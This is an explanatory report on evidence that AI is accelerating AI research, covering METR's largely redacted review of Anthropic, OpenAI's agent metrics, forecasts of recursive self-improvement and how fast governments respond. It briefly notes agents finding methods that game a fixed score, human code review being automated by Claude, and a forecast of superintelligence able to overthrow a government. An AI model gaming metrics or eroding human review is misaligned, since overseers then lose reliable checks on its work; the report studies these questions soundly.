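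The main measure METR could publish was the score of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the past year's gains would have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

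The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so when the index rises twice as fast, effective compute doubles twice as often. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now be growing 100-fold a year.

The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats them.

| Analysis | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace | Time the past year's gains would have taken before |
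|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | 1.7 | 20 months |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| With other developers' models added | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 13 months |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 35 months |

The first row comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models make it much less likely that progress jumped just once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit that explanation. The difference matters because a loop that strengthens itself should keep raising the pace of progress, whereas a single good model would raise capability only once.

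METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Based on both published and unpublished evidence, METR estimates a figure of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

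METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, which is 40% of the progress Anthropic now makes, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

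These results all come from well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the acceleration may be smaller on messier work. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests, which makes further gains harder to see. METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

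As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, so a doubled pace does not mean that Claude builds its own successors. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make such contributions.

### What Anthropic withheld, and who gains from the result

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this material to estimate the returns to research effort, or how far researchers can replace computing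 power. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main conclusion, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it.

METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It depends on AI companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

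Anthropic has reasons both to publicize and to play down progress driven by AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But a company also has reasons not to announce that it has crossed a threshold in its safety policy, and Anthropic's policy contains one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause.

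Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in its public risk report of August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

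METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, sixteen weeks passed before anyone outside the company could read about it. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

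### Code, surveys and supervision at Anthropic

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published figures for Anthropic in June 2026 that are more detailed and harder to interpret. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. This share measures who wrote the code, and a company could reach 80% without producing more research than before.

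The amount of code per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then climbed as Claude began to run code and work for longer without help. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Many of their colleagues thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

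Some of the extra code also went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If the company would never have assigned an engineer to the problem for that long, the fixes were probably worth less than four years of work.

Asking staff avoids counting lines, but their estimates may be wrong. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on even without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR had found that developers can overestimate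 how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), answers also depended heavily on the wording. Participants said that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If AI makes a minor task ten times as fast, people will do more of it, and their speed will rise more than the value of what they produce.

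Researchers would normally measure how much AI speeds up work with a randomised trial, assigning some tasks to be done with AI and others without, then comparing the times. METR (2026) found that its trials had become unreliable because developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the gain. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, in which developers might be more willing to follow the rules.

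Chan and colleagues cite September figures from Anthropic showing that the share of work AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. By Amdahl's law, automating that share would make research at most about 1.35 times as fast. So if AI has doubled the pace of progress, most of its contribution probably still comes from work that people supervise closely.

### OpenAI's figures by type of task

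OpenAI has also published measurements, with more detail about which tasks its agents can do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In another post, OpenAI reported that the research department's median use of agents, measured by how much text they produced, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

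Spending has risen quickly too. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and the November update put the figure at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day.

These are inputs to research. An agent that runs for eight hours may produce less than a good researcher does in one, or nothing at all. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had far more compute by then, so the increase cannot all be due to agents.

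Success rates come closer to measuring what agents achieve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November update, tracked tasks that researchers gave to agents. In October, agents working without help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presented this as a sign that AI development could speed up.

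Success rates varied widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Suppose a project needs three tasks of the first kind and one of the second, and success at one doesn't affect the others. Agents would finish the project unaided about 12% of the time (0.79³ × 0.25). If their success rate were 79% on all four tasks, they would do so about 39% of the time. A person can step in when an agent fails, but then the project moves at that person's speed.

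In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. The success rates also cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. They will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate the share of AI research that agents could do if researchers keep the hardest work for themselves.

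OpenAI sorted its agents' text output by type of work. Coding for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, agents were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring, and one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

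The September report also gives unplanned evidence of how scarce computing power is. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power assigned to that class of model for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, while increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, which suggests that, at least in that part of the company, they were short of computing power more than of experiments to run.

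OpenAI also has a stake in these numbers, because it sells the coding agents whose success it is measuring and has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said in September that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". At the same time, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI itself warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as the measures it published.

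### Tests with a fixed goal

Company records combine the effects of better AI with those of more staff, more chips and different projects. Testing every model on the same task avoids this. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

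The comparison between models is useful, but the factor of 52 depends on how wasteful the original code was. Favaro and Clark warn against expecting the same gain in Anthropic's real training runs. Engineers have already spent years optimising those, so there is less waste to remove.

A second test was closer to open-ended research. The problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model does worse when it learns from the weak model's judgements than when it learns from correct answers, and the aim was to close as much of that gap as possible. If the strong model scored 60% with the weak supervisor and 80% with correct answers, closing the whole gap would mean scoring 80% with the weak supervisor alone.

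Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared what they found and closed 97%. In the example, those results would be scores of about 65% and 79%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people put in during a normal week. They used about $18,000 of compute.

Their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. With a fixed score and many attempts, agents can find methods that work in one small set-up and in few others. A company that wants better products then has to find out which methods still work at full size, which takes large experiments and human judgement. This step matters at least as much for a software intelligence explosion as the 97%.

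Anthropic tested judgement more directly by looking at sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

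So Claude is getting better at avoiding people's mistakes, but has not shown that it can match their good decisions. The test also relies on Claude to judge Claude. Anthropic designed and ran all three tests on its own product. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the company's account.

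### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Several steps separate a faster programmer from a faster-improving AI model, and some of the gain disappears at each one.

Research output can grow much less than the amount of code researchers produce. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of researchers' time, making it instantaneous would at most double the number of projects they complete. If each project used as much code as before, the total amount of code would also only double. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that each project now uses more code, or that much of the new code is less useful.

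Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was still worth as much as before and tried several standard economic models (Kwa 2026). All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. One objection in the online discussion of Kwa's note is that researchers may test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before, so most of the extra code would only confirm that an idea doesn't work.

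The second step, from researchers' work to better software, also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, software progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers who work four times as fast then improve software only twice as fast.

The third step is to get from software progress to overall progress, part of which comes from larger training runs. If software supplied half of past progress and now improves twice as fast, while compute grows at the same rate as before, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast.

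| Researchers work faster by | Software improves faster by | AI progresses faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

By this calculation, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast. If compute's weight in research were two-thirds instead of half, researchers would need to work 27 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

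Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, runs the calculation in the opposite direction. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress doubles in speed without faster growth in compute, software must be improving more than twice as fast. Because the doubling and AI's part in it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three for the software speedup, which implies that AI makes researchers four to nine times as fast.

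Cotra's fourth step accounts for faster progress using up the easier ideas sooner. Each further gain then takes more work, while Anthropic keeps hiring at about the same rate as before, so AI's help has to keep growing just to keep the pace doubled. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten, though substantially higher or lower values are still plausible. At ten, AI would help as much as if each researcher could fit ten working days into one, which is more useful than replacing each researcher with a team of ten.

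According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from their newest internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic thought the earlier fourfold figure was too high. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold would also have required a twelvefold gain by the time of Claude Opus 4.8. Staff now use more capable models, for which the required gain would be larger, so even an accurate twelvefold figure would not show that the loop sustains its own acceleration.

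METR's finding bears on how far researchers can replace computing power. If AI made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and software supplied half of earlier progress, software must now be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them would allow software progress to double at most, however much labour AI supplied. METR's central estimate therefore counts against the most pessimistic view of compute bottlenecks. It is compatible with an elasticity of 0.7, which would still limit software progress to five times its old pace. If the true overall acceleration were only 1.3- or 1.4-fold, even an elasticity of 0.5 would remain possible. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not rule out more compute for experiments.

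### Human review as a bottleneck

Anthropic has already run into a limit of the kind Amdahl's law predicts. Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Staff also now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic expects that once AI writes all the code, people will only review it, and that they will slow AI development if they cannot keep up.

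*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both findings can be true, because slow review can reduce the benefit of faster coding without stopping the pace from rising, and a company can move the bottleneck by changing how it reviews. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the expected acceleration depends on people checking less.

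Anthropic has begun to automate the checking too. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so adding the reviewer to human review is a real improvement. The test did not measure how many of the bugs that people catch the reviewer would miss, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer could replace human review.

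## Forecasts and expert disagreement about the speed

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely a large acceleration was (METR, 2025). They did this more than a year before METR published its findings about Anthropic. Eight of the participants had experience forecasting AI, and the other ten were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events in general.

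Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For instance, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year for two years. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups doubted that growth in physical compute would speed up much, and thought improvements after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

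This is a demanding test because the two-year period must begin by the start of 2027 and average three times the old pace. If 2027 brought two years' worth of progress, 2028 would have to bring four. A forecaster who expected an intelligence explosion in 2029 should have answered no.

METR also asked what would change the forecasters' minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, closing most of the gap between the two groups. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. That is close to Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of three years of progress in one year after full automation, but some superforecasters were still much more doubtful.

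The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the world outside AI. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median forecasts were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even under an assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers, and to people intervening.

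A sample of eighteen people is too small to be representative, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. In a larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

The 2025 forecasters also made their predictions a year before METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Anthropic's pace may be near the survey's threshold. METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models' scores were already rising about twice as fast in that period as before, so doubling that again gives roughly four times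 the earlier pace. But the training compute of language models grew unusually fast before 2020, which raises the survey's baseline. A high pace at one company would also have to last two years to count.

### Dates of automation and speeds afterwards

A forecast can be about when AI takes over AI research or how fast progress goes after that. People often quote one as if it were the other. Two researchers who co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper complained in a July note for METR (2026) that differing definitions of recursive self-improvement had caused a lot of confusion.

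Jack Clark of Anthropic has written that people might soon build an AI system "smart enough to develop its own successor". His claim is about automating AI development and, like Good's original argument, doesn't specify how fast AI would improve.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), covers both automation and what follows it. Patel answered critics on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Three days later, Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, who led the study of computer chess. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an even shorter forecast that Christiano had given Patel.

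| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months | automation |
| Patel | Progress in one year once AI is good at AI research | as much as from GPT-3 to GPT-6 | speed |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | both |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | slightly more likely than not in 2027 | automation |
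| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | over 50% | both |
| Erdil | The same event | about 20% | both |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | median of 2040 | automation |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 | both |

GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel expects about six years of progress in one.

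The probability of both events is the chance of early automation multiplied by the chance that rapid progress follows it. Erdil's 20% could come from a 25% chance of early automation and an 80% chance of rapid progress afterwards, or from an 80% chance of the first and a 25% chance of the second. The difference matters to a government because early automation would mean an explosion was very likely in the first case, but would probably lead to slower progress in the second. Erdil's main doubt is about the speed, so the second reading is closer to his view.

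Erdil's 20% matches the experts' figure in METR's survey, but he was describing a much more extreme event, a software loop that produces something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. That would leave most legislatures no time to pass a law. Erdil is now arguing the sceptical side, and in an earlier interview with Patel, in 2025, he expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can) to take another three decades.

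### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has revised its forecasts several times and has been unusually open about the reasons.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) moved the median date for full coding automation later by three to five years. Most of the shift came from a better model of how AI speeds up research, not from new evidence about AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July.

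Forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful for software engineering that a company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using it. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo had also shortened the tasks he thought such a system would need to complete 80% of the time, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks.

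The latest forecast, from 10 November, came in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. A company with such an AI would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

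They calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They divide METR's estimate of the overall pace, 2 times the earlier rate, by the 1.2 times that Anthropic would have reached without AI. METR's wider range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3, gives a result between 1.2 and 2.1.

Oddly, the scenario predicted more progress than was measured but less acceleration than METR's central estimate. AI of a given ability may help researchers more than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

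### The sceptics' arguments

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, that such an explosion is not imminent. Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

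*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. In OpenAI's data, agents automate only short stretches of research. Returns diminish, so each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Progress had also shown no sign of accelerating. Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace as ideas get harder to find.

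METR's findings at Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, count against the claim that progress was not accelerating. Smith notes, though, that believing them takes some guesswork because much of the data is secret. Naam's estimate of the loop is much more pessimistic than the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which implies that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam agrees that the question needs better data and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

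Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. They are probably right, but ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself put r below 1, as the record of computer chips shows.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more concerned with what happens inside a laboratory. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, Lambert argues that an explosion needs a loop that is closed, that produces bigger gains each time and that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects losses in several places:

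- Agents are good at improving one measure at a time, such as prediction error, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together, and most of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance.
- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day to give them. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions.
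- People still decide which projects get scarce and expensive compute, and Lambert doubts that any company would hand over billions of dollars' worth of it for AI to use in isolation.

Lambert therefore thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Losses of this kind can still leave a large total gain. Suppose each improvement leads to another one 80% as large. The total gain is then five times the first improvement (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). If each were 90% as large as the one before, the total would be ten times the first. A loop that eventually fades out can therefore still produce several years of progress.

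Lambert's claim that directing 10,000 AI workers at a single problem would be nearly impossible now looks weaker, because Live Science reported in September 2026 that about that many agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, still doubts that such swarms add as much as people believe. A proof is also an unusually convenient goal, because a computer can check it. Lambert's point about narrow measures is harder to answer.

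The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that even automating every task would leave work for people. AI will do anything they can specify as a task, but people will still have to do the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they deliver software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

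### How the axes of a chart can decide the answer

Arguments about diminishing returns often rest on a chart, and whether the chart shows them can depend on its axes. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose a company trains models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute in successive years. The first 15-point gain requires nine extra units and the second requires 90, so a chart of the score against compute flattens sharply. A chart of the score against the year, or against the logarithm of compute, is a straight line. If capability is the exponential of the score, as in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies capability by about three million.

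All these charts use the same models and the same money. The flattening comes from the scale of the index and would appear whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. The self-improvement loop depends on how much each extra point on the index speeds up research, which the charts don't measure.

Forecasts of rapid progress depend on similar choices. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates how many times faster AI makes programmers. It subtracts 1 from this number and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Suppose AI made programmers twice as fast six months ago and makes them three times as fast now. The remainder doubled from 1 to 2 in six months, so in another 18 months it would reach 16, and programmers would be 17 times as fast. A straight line fits the same two measurements equally well, but it would make programmers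 only six times as fast by then.

### Three beliefs behind the numbers

Most of the disagreement comes from a few beliefs about research. One is whether better software can keep AI improving itself through many factors of ten on a fixed amount of compute. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Company spending data fit both easy substitution between researchers and compute and almost none, so each forecaster has to judge how easily one can replace the other.

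The forecasters also disagree about how much research depends on judgement. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of a few excellent researchers and the time needed to run their experiments. Patel quotes Ord's remark that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Patel thinks AI companies need working methods more than theories, and gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had found its central mechanism, attention, useful before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistent searching might have been enough, but hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas and did not know which to pursue.

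The last belief is that progress on tasks that are easy to check will carry over to tasks that are not. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also points out that people invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, yet both proved useful far more widely.

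These examples show that a method found on a narrow task can generalise, but not how often this happens, because people remember the methods that did. The result of Anthropic's supervision experiment, for example, did not transfer cleanly to larger models. Forecasters who expect most such results to transfer will expect rapid progress soon after automation, while those who expect few to transfer will agree with Lambert.

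### How much weight forecasts can bear

Forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite error. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the previous best model. With a doubling time of 131 days, the longest time horizon would exceed 60 hours by the end of the year, although the margin of error on METR's 12-hour estimate already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

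Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Patel and the AI Futures Project both cite METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, both forecasts lose some of their support. Patel and the AI Futures Project interpret that evidence, but they don't add any new measurement of how easily researchers can replace compute.

A forecast is more useful to an institution when it includes an observation that would change it. METR's survey used performance on month-long research projects, which a government could ask companies to test. The shortest forecasts assume that nobody intervenes. The AI Futures Project's date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three chance applies only if nothing slows progress.

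## How long institutions take to respond

Whether anyone could intervene before the shortest forecasts came true depends partly on how quickly governments act. The table gives some idea of this by dating ten past responses, from the first COVID-19 travel restrictions to a nuclear arms treaty. "Noticed" is the date a problem became plain to officials or, for most laws, the date someone first formally proposed a law. People usually worry about a problem for some time before anyone drafts a bill, so the totals for laws are probably too short.

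| Response | Noticed | Decided | In effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US entry ban, COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 31 January 2020 | 2 February 2020 | 33 days |
| First lockdown in England | 31 December 2019 | 23 March 2020 | 26 March 2020 | 86 days |
| US framework after Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 116 days |
| EU postponement of its own AI rules | 19 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
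| Tighter US chip export rules | November 2022 | October 2023 | November 2023 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
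| INF Treaty on nuclear missiles | 1976 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 12 years |

The list also flatters institutions because it includes only cases in which they eventually acted.

### Laws on AI and chips

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 came out. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, during negotiations, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The part of the Act most relevant to self-improving AI therefore covers a technology that became prominent after the Commission had written its draft. Makers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the power to fine them took effect a year later.

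The rules for high-risk uses have taken longest. Companies need technical standards that explain how to comply, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

The EU took eight months to postpone some of its AI rules. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed that rules for AI that analyses CVs or assesses loan applications apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the change came into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes were mostly cosmetic and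 only gave Brussels more time. Still, the EU showed that it can legislate this quickly when the change is narrow and existing law sets a deadline.

California's legislature began work on an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a lighter law about transparency. SB 53 came into effect about a year after it was introduced in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which has very similar provisions, is due to apply from January 2027.

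Chip controls can take effect faster. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the whole rule was in effect within two weeks. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip with its connections slowed enough to stay within the limits. The department took a year to restrict such chips, and a government cannot recall chips that companies have already delivered. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on the H800, another chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rule.

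### The US response to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected companies and organisations. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". On 7 April the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of them were already in Washington for another event, which probably made the meeting quicker to arrange.

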